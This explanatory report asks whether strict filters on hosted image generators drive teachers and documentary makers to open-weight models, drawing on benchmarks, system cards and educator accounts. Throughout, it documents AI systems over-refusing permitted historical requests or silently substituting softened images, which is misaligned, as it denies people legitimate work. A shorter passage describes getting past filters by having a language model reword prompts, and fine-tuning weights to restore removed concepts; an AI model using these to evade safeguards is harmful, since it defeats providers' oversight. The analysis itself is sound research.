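# Do strict image filters push history teachers and documentary makers to open-weight models?

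## What is the claim, and how do hosted and open-weight image generators differ?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Hosted generators run on a company's servers and are used through a website or an app, so the company can filter both the requests and the results. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights), so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine or a rented one. Filters on hosted generators block some requests for pictures of atrocities, propaganda and extremist symbols. Critics argue that this sends people with good reasons for asking, such as teachers and documentary makers, to open-weight models with few or no safeguards, which would mean that strict filters protect less than they seem to.

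Suppose a history teacher preparing a lesson on prewar Germany asks a hosted generator for a shopping street in 1938 with Nazi banners, and is told that her request breaks the content policy. This example is invented, but similar refusals have been reported. In *AI doesn't understand race*, Nover describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's DALL-E would not draw an American soldier of the Second World War, although it drew one of the First. In a 2023 post on Adobe's user forum, *unable to generate image violation*, a user complained that a request for a charge at Gettysburg worked until they added the word "Confederate". In *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education*, an account of her October 2024 talk, Richardson-Walden, director of a digital memory lab at the University of Sussex, wrote that existing guardrails "may be too extreme" for Holocaust education.

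Hosted image generators can refuse a request without showing a refusal message. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) sent 161 prompts about people and social stigma to five hosted generators. When a generator refused, it usually rejected the prompt or made the image and then withheld it. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator also returned black screens, blurred pictures, requests for a more specific prompt, and sets with fewer than the usual four images. In this report, a refusal means that the user gets no image, a blocked image or a message declining the request.

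A refusal is an over-refusal if the provider's own policy would allow the picture, or if the picture poses no real risk. Refusing the teacher's street scene may well be an over-refusal. When OpenAI loosened its image rules in March 2025, its head of model behaviour, Jang (2025), wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that swastikas can appear in genuinely educational contexts and that banning them completely could shut down meaningful conversations.

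### The argument in five claims

An early version of the argument came from Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI efforts. According to VentureBeat's *Google Gemini’s wokeness sparks debate over AI censorship*, he seized on a refusal by Google's Gemini to depict a man in Tiananmen Square in 1989 as evidence that society needs open models. For LeCun the move to open models was the remedy. Critics of strict filters now count the same move as a cost, and for that they need five things to be true:

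1. Hosted generators refuse legitimate historical requests.
2. The refused users still want a generated image.
3. They move to open-weight models and not elsewhere.
4. Those models lack safeguards.
5. The result is worse than if the hosted generator had complied.

Each of these claims can be tested separately. Researchers can count refusals by running a list of prompts through the hosted generators. They need surveys or usage records to find out what refused users want and where they go. They can test the claim about safeguards by running the same prompts on the open-weight models. To test the claim about results, they need to compare the picture the teacher ends up making, and anything else the new tool shows her, with the picture the hosted generator would have given her.

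The share of requests that move to open-weight models is the product of three rates: refusal, continued demand and switching. If, hypothetically, hosted generators refuse 30 of every 100 legitimate historical requests, half of the refused users still want a generated picture, and one in five of those users turns to an open-weight model, then 3 of the 100 requests end up there. Halving any one of the rates halves the total, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that filters push many users to open-weight models.

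The claim assumes that teachers still want an image after a hosted generator refuses to make it, which isn't true of all of them. One Holocaust educator has come to believe that the risks of recreating Holocaust scenes with AI outweigh the educational benefits (*Holocaust education has a growing Gen AI problem*, 2026). Such a teacher loses nothing when a generator refuses. Other teachers do have a use for the tools. One, writing for the American Historical Association, set an assignment in which students reworked a historical image to learn how easily people can manipulate pictures, and expects more students to choose AI tools for it in future.

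A second complaint, often made alongside this one, is that refusals could help erase memories of past suffering. *Shall androids dream of genocides* (2023) raises this concern, though it accepts that banning atrocity prompts can be a safe option. Richardson-Walden similarly worries about the Holocaust becoming invisible in everyday tools. This harm is greatest when refused users give up, whereas the first complaint depends on displacement, meaning that refused users move to another tool to make the same image. Evidence that teachers simply drop the idea would therefore support the complaint about memory but weaken the one about displacement.

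### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most of the models at issue are diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds varying amounts of random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures, then adjusts a neural network until it can estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and starts from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the current image, and the program removes some of it. After enough steps, a coherent picture remains. *Out of the Black Forest*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the Flux models from the German company Black Forest Labs, describes a last stage in which a separately trained decoder renders the finished image. The banners in the teacher's street would come from patterns the network learned across many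 pictures, so they may be wrong in detail.

### Where a provider can step in

A developer can restrict an image generator as early as the training stage, by leaving out pictures it does not want the model to learn from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which documents the safety measures of a current hosted generator, mentions classifiers that help keep explicit material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of the training data. But Riccio and colleagues note that retraining a large model is expensive and that curating its data can have counter-intuitive effects.

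The prompt filter comes next. In OpenAI's current system, a language model checks each request against policy before the image model receives it. A second monitor then checks the text again, along with any uploaded pictures. Older filters could be cruder. 404 Media found that Bing Image Creator blocked prompts naming Adolf Hitler or Joseph Stalin but accepted those naming Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler.

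A provider can also rewrite the prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from 2023, describes a process that removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. A teacher who asked such a system for a named dictator could get a picture of an anonymous man in uniform, with no notice that anything had changed. A count of refusals would miss this case, as well as cases where the generator substitutes a different subject. Computer Weekly's *Researchers say AI fails to describe complexities of Holocaust* quotes from a briefing by Richardson-Walden's lab, which said DALL-E had responded to requests for Holocaust images with images of a wreath, or of elderly hands and a barbed wire fence.

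Developers can also restrict the model itself, either by training it further so that it stops producing a given concept or by steering it away from that concept during the denoising steps. Riccio and colleagues report that concept erasure works for some kinds of content but that cleverly built prompts can get around it.

The last point is the output classifier, a separate program that inspects the finished picture and blocks it if it seems to break the rules. Many of the black rectangles come from this classifier. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of prompts that look risky but are harmless, attributes the refusals of the hosted FLUX1.1-Pro to an external checker of this sort.

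Adding more of these layers can also block requests that policy allows. OpenAI (2025) tested its GPT-4o image generator on conversations that outside testers had built to get past its safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system accepted 94.1% of the requests that policy allowed. When the chat model could also refuse, that fell to 85.6%, while the share of cases without a policy-violating output rose from 95.5% to 97.1%. Whether a teacher gets her street scene can therefore depend on which layers are in use, even when the image model is the same.

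### What survives a download

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the effects of whatever the developer did to the training data and the model, but not the prompt filter, the rewriting or the monitoring, which are separate software on the company's servers. A developer can offer an output classifier for download alongside the model, but the user decides whether to run it. Cheng and colleagues had to switch on an external safety checker themselves when they tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an open-weight model from Stability AI. OpenAI marks the origin of pictures from its current generator with signed metadata and an invisible watermark, whereas pictures made on a user's own computer have such marks only if the software there adds them.

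Some open-weight models do have safeguards. *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, Black Forest Labs' documentation for a small downloadable model, describes extra safety training and a final outside evaluation before release. The company reports that the model resisted abusive prompts better than leading open-weight rivals. However, the evaluation focused on synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, so good results are little guide to how the model handles requests for a swastika or a forged photograph of a massacre.

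### Fine-tunes and LoRAs

People who download an open-weight model can also change it by training it further on a chosen style or subject. The resulting version is called a fine-tune, and its maker is often a hobbyist. Full fine-tuning can alter every parameter and produces a new file as large as the original.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) gets much of the same effect from a small add-on file. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. A matrix *W* with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, for example, holds about 9.4 million numbers. A LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* (3,072 × 16) and *A* (16 × 3,072), so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, which together hold 98,304 numbers, roughly 1% as many as *W*. The user loads the file on top of the base model and can remove it or combine it with other LoRAs. Black Forest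 Labs offers a LoRA for its FLUX.1 Depth model as a separate download.

A documentary maker could use a folder of street photographs to teach a model the look of the 1930s in this way. The same technique can teach a model things its developer tried to leave out, so a safety test of the base model does not show what a fine-tune, or the base model with a LoRA added, will produce.

### One name for two kinds of product

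The Flux family includes both hosted and downloadable models. In the first generation, Flux.1 pro ran only through Black Forest Labs' servers, while the dev and schnell versions were downloadable. The company still offers both kinds: its current FLUX 3 Image is hosted, and the smaller FLUX 3 Image Klein has open weights. Cheng and colleagues found that FLUX1.1-Pro blocked most of their harmless prompts about violence, but they tested the hosted product, with its external checker and its safety tolerance at the lowest setting. Their result does not show how a Flux model behaves when run on a laptop.

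The same goes for Stable Diffusion. Riccio and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion 3 as a commercial service from Stability AI, whose terms forbid violent and "shocking" content. Cheng and colleagues tested the later open-weight version and saw almost no refusals. Anyone who reports only that "Stable Diffusion refused" or "Flux allowed it" leaves out where the model was running, which matters most here.

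### The other exits

An open-weight model on her own computer is only one of the places the refused teacher can go.

- She can reword the prompt. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts that touched on illegal activities, and the refusal rate of DALL-E 3 on the web fell from 74% to 3%. Only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, generally preserved the sense, while swapping out the sensitive words often lost it. "Red banners" may get past a filter and leave her without the picture she needed.
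- She can try another hosted generator. Filters differ a good deal: in *Generic visuality of war* (2025), a study of prompts about Russia's war against Ukraine, the Kandinsky generator refused 49% and Midjourney none. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* described xAI's Grok 3 in 2025 as placing almost no restrictions on images. A permissive answer may still be incomplete, since Midjourney drew German soldiers for Nover but no swastikas.
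- She can use an open-weight model on somebody else's server. This spares her the installation, and it gives the host a chance to put filters back. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, the page for its hosted trial of that model, lists NVIDIA's own guardrail software in the terms.
- She can look for an archive picture. For a German street in 1938 this is an obvious choice, because photographs exist. It helps less with events that nobody photographed.
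- She can pay an illustrator, if there is a budget.
- She can give up and teach the lesson without the image.

These exits differ in how much money, equipment, skill, time and permission a user needs to change tools. Switching to another hosted generator takes a browser tab and perhaps a new account. Running a model locally takes a suitable graphics card, some technical confidence and, on a school computer, probably the consent of whoever manages it. Hardware has become less of an obstacle. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Models Overview*, updated in April 2026, states that the klein models run on consumer graphics cards. It also lists them on the company's servers at prices from $0.014, so a user can try an open-weight model without downloading anything.

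The critics' argument holds only if enough users who are refused an image choose open-weight models over easier alternatives. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Increasing censorship of images and prompts*, a user who had run into refusals from both OpenAI and Adobe Firefly asked, "where do I go from OpenAI?" One reply suggested Google, which is also a hosted service.

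## How often do hosted generators refuse requests for images of the past?

Nobody appears to have published a refusal rate for historical requests. The closest figures come from OVERT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues of harmless prompts that look risky. It has categories for violence and eight other subjects but none for history. People have also described what happened when they asked for pictures of the Holocaust, the war in Ukraine or a Roman general. Most of these reports date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI has since loosened its rules, so older refusals are weak evidence that the same requests would be refused today.

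### How OVERT works

OVERT contains 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories: private information about individuals, public information about organisations, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence. It also has 1,785 harmful prompts, without which a system that accepted everything would look perfect.

Cheng and colleagues took most of their material from WildGuardMix, a large collection of test prompts for language models, and chose harmless questions that such models tend to refuse. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to turn these into image requests and add variations. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for a picture of his motor vehicle record. The original prompts about violence and discrimination were too mild or too strange to trigger a refusal,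 so the researchers used Gemini to write new ones for those two categories from instructions and examples.

The researchers then had Gemini label every prompt as harmful or harmless, and removed the harmful ones and near-duplicates. They also ran each prompt through another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times and kept only those it refused at least a set number of times, ranging from once for self-harm to all eight for illegal activities. Because of this last step, the prompts in OVERT are borderline cases, and a 30% refusal rate on them doesn't mean that 30% of ordinary harmless requests are refused.

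Gemini had written and judged the prompts, so two of the researchers labelled 100 prompts from each category by hand. They agreed with at least 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category, and with all of them for violence. Gemini made the harmful set by rewriting harmless prompts into closely matched harmful ones. For example, it changed a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger into a photograph of a crime scene with the dagger beside a body.

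Cheng and colleagues tested Google's Imagen 3, FLUX1.1-Pro, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and two versions of DALL-E 3, one on the ChatGPT website and one accessed through the API, which lets developers connect their own software to the model. They gave each system 200 harmless prompts per category, except the ChatGPT website, which they tested by hand with 100. They counted an error message, a written refusal or a blacked-out picture as a refusal. For Stable Diffusion, they counted a flag from the separate safety checker. They considered a response to a harmful prompt safe if the system refused, or if at least two of three image-reading AI models classified the result as harmless.

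| System | Harmless prompts refused, average | Harmless violence prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts, average | Safe responses to harmful violence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 32.5% | 57.5% | 69.0% |
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 15.0% | 67.4% | 64.0% |
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 34.0% | 82.5% | 77.0% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 86.5% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 18.5% |

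DALL-E 3 on the website had the highest average refusal rate, 51.7%. It refused 88% and 91% of harmless prompts in the two categories about private and public information, and without those categories its average would be 41%. They have little to do with history, so the 34% refusal rate for violence is probably a better starting point for a teacher. That figure is based on only 100 prompts, so sampling error alone could move it by about nine points either way.

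Stable Diffusion refused almost nothing because it had no protection except the checker, which looks mainly for sexual content.

### Does a safer system have to refuse more?

Systems that refused more harmless prompts also tended to respond safely to more harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.898 between the two, where 1 means the two rankings are in the same order and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness.

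The reported correlation coefficient presumably covers the points in the paper's main chart, which plots each system separately for four broad groups of categories. Ranking the five systems by their overall averages gives a weaker correlation of 0.70, and dropping Stable Diffusion lowers it to 0.40. Four systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but much of the trade-off seems to come from the difference between Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that refused almost nothing, and the four hosted systems, which refused a lot.

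On average, the DALL-E 3 API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro and responded safely to more harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model to judge the request. This suggests that Google and Black Forest Labs could have refused fewer harmless requests without making their generators less safe overall.

For violence, which matters more to history teachers, the API's advantage is less clear. It refused the fewest harmless prompts of the four hosted systems, at 15%, but it also responded safely to the fewest harmful ones, at 64%. FLUX1.1-Pro was at the other extreme, refusing nearly nine in ten harmless prompts and responding safely to 97% of harmful ones. The API's results therefore don't show that a provider could relax its violence filter without reducing safety.

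How often DALL-E 3 refuses a request depends heavily on the filter. The website refused more than twice as many harmless violence prompts as the API did. Cheng and colleagues guess that OpenAI applied stricter policies to the website because it serves a wider public. A teacher would normally use the website, while a production company with a programmer might use the API, so the teacher could get more refusals from the same model.

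Some systems also refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. DALL-E 3 on the website refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. One harmless prompt asked for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes. Some systems refused it but accepted its harmful counterpart, a realistic scene of people charting such routes in a warehouse. Making the filters uniformly stricter or looser wouldn't have fixed these errors.

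### Harmless violence and historical violence

The violence prompts in OVERT mostly place exaggerated violence in a safe setting, such as a play, a film or a game. One asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in *Minecraft*. A teacher who wants a picture of the dead after a battle is asking about real violence, so her prompt may look more like a request for a crime-scene photograph than one for a scene from *Macbeth*. The hosted systems refused between 53.5% and 97% of the harmful violence prompts outright. If their filters treat a historical massacre like a modern crime scene, teachers could face refusal rates in that range when they ask for images of atrocities.

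But many historical requests contain no violence. Generators are unlikely to refuse requests for a medieval market or a 1950s kitchen at anything like the OVERT rates, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately removed prompts that were too innocent. The benchmark therefore can't provide a general refusal rate for historical images, or even a rough upper or lower limit.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. When Cheng and colleagues made a smaller set of prompts from a different collection, Imagen 3 refused 20% of the harmless violence prompts instead of 32.5%. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), Imagen 3 refused no prompts in any subject or region.

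By contrast, almost all of DALL-E 3's refusals in the same study were of political prompts, and the rate varied with language and country. It refused 72% of political prompts in simplified Chinese for China, 66% in traditional Chinese for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine and 50% for Russia. The rates for English-speaking countries were under 17%. A prompt counted as refused only if up to 25 attempts produced no picture, so trying again would rarely have helped. The prompts weren't specifically historical, but many lessons on the twentieth century cover politics in the countries with high refusal rates. A rate measured with American examples could greatly understate how often a teacher in Kyiv or Taipei would be refused.

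Researchers have built benchmarks from historical scenes to study accuracy rather than refusals. *AnachroBench* (2026) adds later inventions to images from 1870 to 1929 and tests whether AI models can spot them. *Synthetic History* (2025) checks generated pictures of everyday activities in different historical periods for anachronisms. A refusal benchmark for history would need prompts like those teachers and film-makers write, including some about atrocities and extremist symbols, run repeatedly on current hosted services.

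### Requests for the Holocaust

The best-known complaints about historical refusals concern the Holocaust. Richardson-Walden illustrated her October 2024 talk with results from Midjourney and from DALL-E inside ChatGPT. According to Computer Weekly, her lab later made the stronger claim, in a policy briefing, that image generators refuse almost every request for a Holocaust picture and show the user their content rules instead. The lab said DALL-E could offer only a wreath, elderly hands, barbed wire and "an image that looks like a ghost in a library".

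"Almost every" is a strong claim from someone who knows the subject well, but the article gives no number of prompts and no breakdown by generator. The claim is expert testimony about the products of 2024, so it isn't comparable to the percentages measured in OVERT.

Richardson-Walden worries that if AI systems become one of the main places where people get information, and keep refusing to depict the Holocaust while showing other historical events, people will come across it less and less. What they did see would be abstract, like the wreath. She told the news agency AAP that "we risk making the Holocaust invisible" and that this could have devastating consequences.

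She doesn't want providers to remove their filters. In her account of the talk, she called it a relief that people can't simply "imagine" the Holocaust with these tools, and she told Computer Weekly that guardrails are better than false or distorted pictures. She hopes technology companies will work out a middle ground with her lab and bodies such as the UN.

Her argument is a forecast that can't be tested by counting refusals, and it depends on how far people come to rely on image generators for knowledge of the past. For now, a teacher whose request is refused can still find photographs of the camps in an archive or through a search engine. The danger would be greater for students who relied only on the generator, or if chatbots applied the same restrictions to written answers. Computer Weekly describes a different problem with written answers, which is that ChatGPT reduces a complicated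 history to a headline and bullet points.

Richardson-Walden also noted that users can easily get around some of the blocks, with questionable results. Wise (2025) reported in *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* that AAP's fact-checking team tried several popular free generators and within seconds had realistic pictures of Adolf Hitler and Winston Churchill in a warm embrace. Wise doesn't name the generators or say how many requests failed, but the test shows that at least one free tool drew Hitler in spring 2025, when, according to Richardson-Walden, many models blocked his name.

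Both observations can be true if filters respond to particular words and those words differ between services. A teacher can then fail to get an accurate scene from one generator while someone else gets an absurd one from another.

### A war and a Roman general

In *Generic visuality of war*, Mykola Makhortykh and Miglė Bareikytė counted refusals. In March 2024 they asked Midjourney and the Russian generator Kandinsky for professional photographs of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns. Each prompt described the place as under attack, occupied or liberated, by either Russia or NATO, for a total of 246 combinations. The NATO scenes were fictional, and the researchers included them because Russian propaganda contains such claims.

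Midjourney generated an image for every prompt, including those about Russian occupations of Kyiv and Lviv that never happened. Kandinsky's refusal rate of 49% understates its blocking, because it also rejected any prompt containing the word "Ukraine", so the researchers had to drop their plan to include Ukraine as a third party. Kandinsky blocked every prompt about a Russian attack but generated images for some of the prompts about NATO attacks. It also blocked prompts about "liberation" by Russia, even though the Kremlin itself describes the war that way.

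Makhortykh and Bareikytė see this pattern as censorship of a subject that is sensitive for the Russian government. A general restriction on violent images can't explain the pattern. Anyone documenting the war with Kandinsky would have faced a political restriction that Midjourney users did not.

A documentary maker could have sent Midjourney hundreds of requests without a refusal and still had no usable pictures. When the prompt described Mariupol or Popasna as occupied by Russia, the model mostly produced attractive, undamaged towns with Orthodox churches, although the Russian army had destroyed both places. Pictures from both generators contained few people, so the victims and the perpetrators were largely missing.

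Filters have also blocked subjects that hardly anyone would consider sensitive. 404 Media reported in *Et Tu, Bing?* that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which ran on DALL-E 3, blocked "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" during its preview. "Caesar" and "Aurelius" on their own worked, and so did Caligula, Nero and Commodus, whose lives were more violent. Microsoft replied that it was taking a "measured approach" and might block prompts that could be harmful even if they looked harmless, and promised to adjust the system in response to feedback.

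The Caesar episode was probably harmless, since a teacher could delete one word and carry on. Deleting the blocked word is not such an easy fix when that word is "Holocaust". The episode also happened during a preview that ended long ago.

### OpenAI changes its rules

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and relaxed its content rules. Two days later, Jang explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. She admitted that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)".

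OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw public figures and hateful symbols, which it had previously refused to do, according to *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation*. It allowed swastikas in educational or neutral contexts if the picture didn't clearly endorse an extremist cause. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* explained that famous people who didn't want to appear had to opt out. A lesson on Nazi Germany is likely to need pictures of both a swastika and a well-known politician, so the new rules removed two obstacles. The Decoder suspected that competition from xAI and changing American attitudes to content moderation influenced the decision.

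A hosted generator may refuse a request even when its written policy allows it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows that, with all its safety layers on, GPT-4o's new image generator refused about one in seven permitted requests. That figure comes from testers who were trying to get past the safeguards, so ordinary users would probably have been refused less often.

OpenAI has since released three successors to that generator, numbered 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. In its *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026), OpenAI says it used to check whether content matched a list of categories and now looks more at whether the resulting picture could do real harm. If the new method works as described, a museum scene with a swastika should be more likely to be allowed than before.

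The same document introduces a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a request that breaks the rules into an acceptable picture. Before filtering, the ordinary mode produced a forbidden image for 22% of the prompts OpenAI had written to provoke violations, and the thinking mode for 6.7%. A teacher could face the wreath problem again if the system wrongly classified her propaganda poster as a violation and returned a softened version.

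The latest version, ChatGPT Images 2.5, blocks somewhat less. OpenAI tested it on prompts designed to produce hateful images. One of the version's two models blocked 11.9% of them and answered 87.7% with a picture that followed the rules, compared with 16.9% and 82.7% for version 2.0. The share of forbidden hateful images that reached the user stayed at 0.36%. Blocks of extremist content also fell, from 20.5% to 15.4%, but judging from the percentages, the set probably had only 39 prompts, so the difference is two pictures.

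Neither document reports how often the system refuses requests that it should accept. OpenAI published detailed figures on the harmful pictures that its filters miss, but a teacher can learn very little from them about how likely her own requests are to be refused.

OpenAI's current usage policies could still rule out some historical work. They prohibit convincing deepfakes, including "sensitive imagery of real people, places or events". A photorealistic picture of a real massacre might count as a deepfake, even if it is for a lesson. A drawing of the same scene seems less likely to violate the policies, since nobody would mistake it for evidence.

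### What the other providers permit

Google's written standard is looser. The Verge's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* (2025) quotes the Gemini app's stated goal of being as helpful as possible while avoiding results that could cause "real-world harm or offense". That goal is too general to settle most historical cases. For example, a swastika in a street scene is bound to offend some people, but a teacher can't tell from the goal whether Gemini will draw it.

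In practice, Google's Nano Banana Pro allowed a great deal. The Verge used the free version and met "no resistance whatsoever" when it asked for images of an aeroplane flying into the twin towers and a gunman in the bushes of Dealey Plaza, where John F. Kennedy was shot. The generator identified both events unprompted and added the dates. PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) also reported few safeguards on the likenesses of real people. For *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked the generator to illustrate 30 false claims about politicians, health and well-known brands, and it produced an image for every one.

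For the other large providers, the best evidence is patchy and comes from how their products have behaved. Midjourney drew every scene of the war in Ukraine it was asked for, but Nover couldn't get a swastika from it and Richardson-Walden had trouble getting images of the Holocaust. xAI's Grok 3 had almost no restrictions in 2025. The evidence against Adobe is a few complaints, including the 2023 one about the word "Confederate". These observations are more than a year old, and the companies may have tightened or loosened their filters since.

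### Are the filters still strict in late 2026?

The most recent refusal figures come from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the stereotypes in what image models draw when a prompt leaves out details such as race or gender. The researchers sent 1,831 neutral descriptions to several generators and asked for three pictures of each. A typical description is of a woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture for 0.3% of the requests. Google's Nano Banana 2, a newer and lighter model than Nano Banana Pro, failed for 21.2%, mostly on prompts that came from stereotypes about race, religion and profession.

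The prompts contain no battles or banners, and a wedding should pass any filter. The 0.3% for GPT Image 2 therefore shows only that OpenAI's system rarely fails on everyday scenes. The figure for Nano Banana 2 is much more surprising. Dai and colleagues counted missing pictures, and some may be missing for technical reasons, but failures that cluster in sensitive subjects suggest a filter. If a Google model returns nothing for a fifth of such mild prompts, historians have some reason to expect trouble with pictures of slavery or religious persecution.

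Hosted generators now often fulfil even clearly objectionable requests. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports that current hosted models generated all but 2.2% to 6.2% of a set of hateful picture stories.

The filters of DALL-E 3 on the ChatGPT website and of FLUX1.1-Pro could fairly be called strict, at least for violence. Those of the leading hosted generators of late 2026 are more uneven than strict, because the outcome varies with the service, the subject and apparently the language of the prompt. OpenAI explicitly allows extremist symbols in educational pictures, and in late 2025 a free Google tool drew the attacks of 11 September on request.

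Critics who rely on refusals from 2023 or 2024 are mostly describing products that the companies have since replaced. A teacher who asks ChatGPT for a picture of a German shopping street is more likely to get one today than she was then, although nobody has measured how much more likely. There is no current refusal rate for realistic pictures of atrocities, the requests most likely to be refused.

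## Have history teachers and documentary makers moved to open-weight models?

Some may have, but no published study seems to have measured it. The evidence comes from professional guidelines, interviews, accounts of individual projects and surveys of similar groups. One of the projects described below clearly moved from hosted generators to an open-weight model, and its makers say they wanted more accurate local detail.

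A history teacher who uses Stable Diffusion may never have had an image request refused. She may like that it is free, that she can train it on her own photographs, or that her prompts stay on her own computer. Asking whether she would still have switched if the hosted generator had made the image she wanted helps show whether filters were the reason.

### How many people could filters push away?

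Image filters can push only people who already try to generate pictures of the past to open-weight models. A general figure for AI use among teachers would overstate the size of that group, because it would include teachers who only use ChatGPT to write quizzes. Even a figure for image generation would include teachers who only want uncontroversial scenes, such as a medieval market.

Newsletter writers offer a rough comparison. *Using Generative A.I. Responsibly in Writing*, by hxlibraries, reports that the newsletter company Substack surveyed 2,000 of its writers, who cited image creation more than any other use of AI. The tools they used most were ChatGPT, Claude, Grammarly, Gemini and Grok. All five are hosted services, and no downloadable image model made the list. However, the list covers every kind of AI use, including proofreading, so it doesn't show which tools made the images. Writers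 who illustrate every post also have more reason to generate images than most teachers do.

Siddiqui recalls in *Prompt Exploration of AI Image Diffusion Models for Students* that almost none of his students had tried an image generator around 2021 and 2022. Later students were less amazed by the results and tended to use language models such as ChatGPT more. This is one teacher's impression, but it suggests that students who are familiar with AI don't necessarily make many images with it.

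Better figures for museums may come from the Museums Association's *How are you using AI?* (2026), a survey of UK museum and heritage workers on how they use AI and what benefits and drawbacks they have found. The survey closed on 20 October 2026, and the association plans to present the results on 9 December. The results could show how many museum workers generate images, but they won't show whether filters have changed anyone's choice of tool unless the association also asked about refusals.

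Documentary makers have been generating images since at least 2023. In the Society of American Archivists' podcast *Archives in Context Season 9 Episode 6* (2026), Rachel Antell, who finds and licenses old material for films as an archival producer, described a film she worked on in spring 2023. It needed a photograph of a woman from the early 1900s, but Antell and a colleague searched thoroughly and concluded that none existed. The film-makers included a generated photograph in a cut of the film, and Antell and her colleague couldn't tell that it was synthetic.

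Cost may encourage more documentary makers to use generated images. Antell said they rely less and less on archive material because they struggle to pay for it, and that archives' profits from licensing have fallen by about 30% in a couple of years. Her colleague Stephanie Jenkins said local television news can cost $24,000 per minute of use. A generated picture costs very little by comparison. But Antell also said some productions use a great deal of synthetic material and others use none, so these cost pressures can't tell us how many documentary makers use generated images.

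The number of teachers and documentary makers who might switch to open-weight models is therefore unknown. An example with invented numbers shows how it could be calculated for teachers. Suppose that out of 1,000 history teachers, 200 make pictures for lessons, and 50 of those ask for atrocities or extremist symbols. Suppose also that each of the 50 makes ten such requests a year and that generators refuse 10% of them at random. Each teacher would then have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of at least one refusal, so roughly 33 would be refused at least once. If one in five of them switched to an open-weight model, that would be six or seven teachers.

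In this example, most of the people who make sensitive requests have at least one refused, even though the filter refuses only a tenth of their requests. They are still a small part of the profession. Real refusals cluster around particular words and subjects, so the same teachers would be refused repeatedly and fewer than 33 would be affected.

### Why some professionals avoid generators altogether

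Some historians object to generated pictures of atrocities even when an image generator will produce them. *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) collects essays that grew out of a workshop at the University of Washington. In one essay, Jana Keck of the German Historical Institute in Washington asks whether heritage institutions should use generative AI to imagine what cannot be seen, and answers "not with current tools and practices".

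Besides factual mistakes, she objects that diffusion models repeatedly draw women as implausibly young, slim and white, and often subtly sexualise them. She blames the training data and the models' design. She also worries that merging victims' photographs with millions of unrelated pictures could strip them of their history a second time. Prompts meant to make victims look "more Jewish" risk reducing Jewish identity to a set of features. Museums rarely label AI-generated pictures clearly, and children and general audiences often can't see what is wrong with them.

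Keck recommends that institutions not use diffusion models for Holocaust visuals. She asks those that use generative AI anyway to mark any invented person or stage of life as speculative, label all AI content unambiguously, and document the models and methods. She gives Midjourney as her example of what to avoid, but she also names Stable Diffusion when describing the problem, and her objections apply to both. Someone who follows her advice therefore has no reason to download a model after a refusal. Keck would prefer that institutions use art that people make from testimony and research, such as Amy Kurzweil's drawings of the life of her grandfather, who survived the Holocaust.

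Some institutions disagree. Keck reports that some have already colourised photographs of victims, and that others have used pictures of adult survivors to generate images of them as children. She doesn't name these projects because she wants to avoid blaming them publicly, so outsiders can't check which tools they used or whether any switched tools after a refusal.

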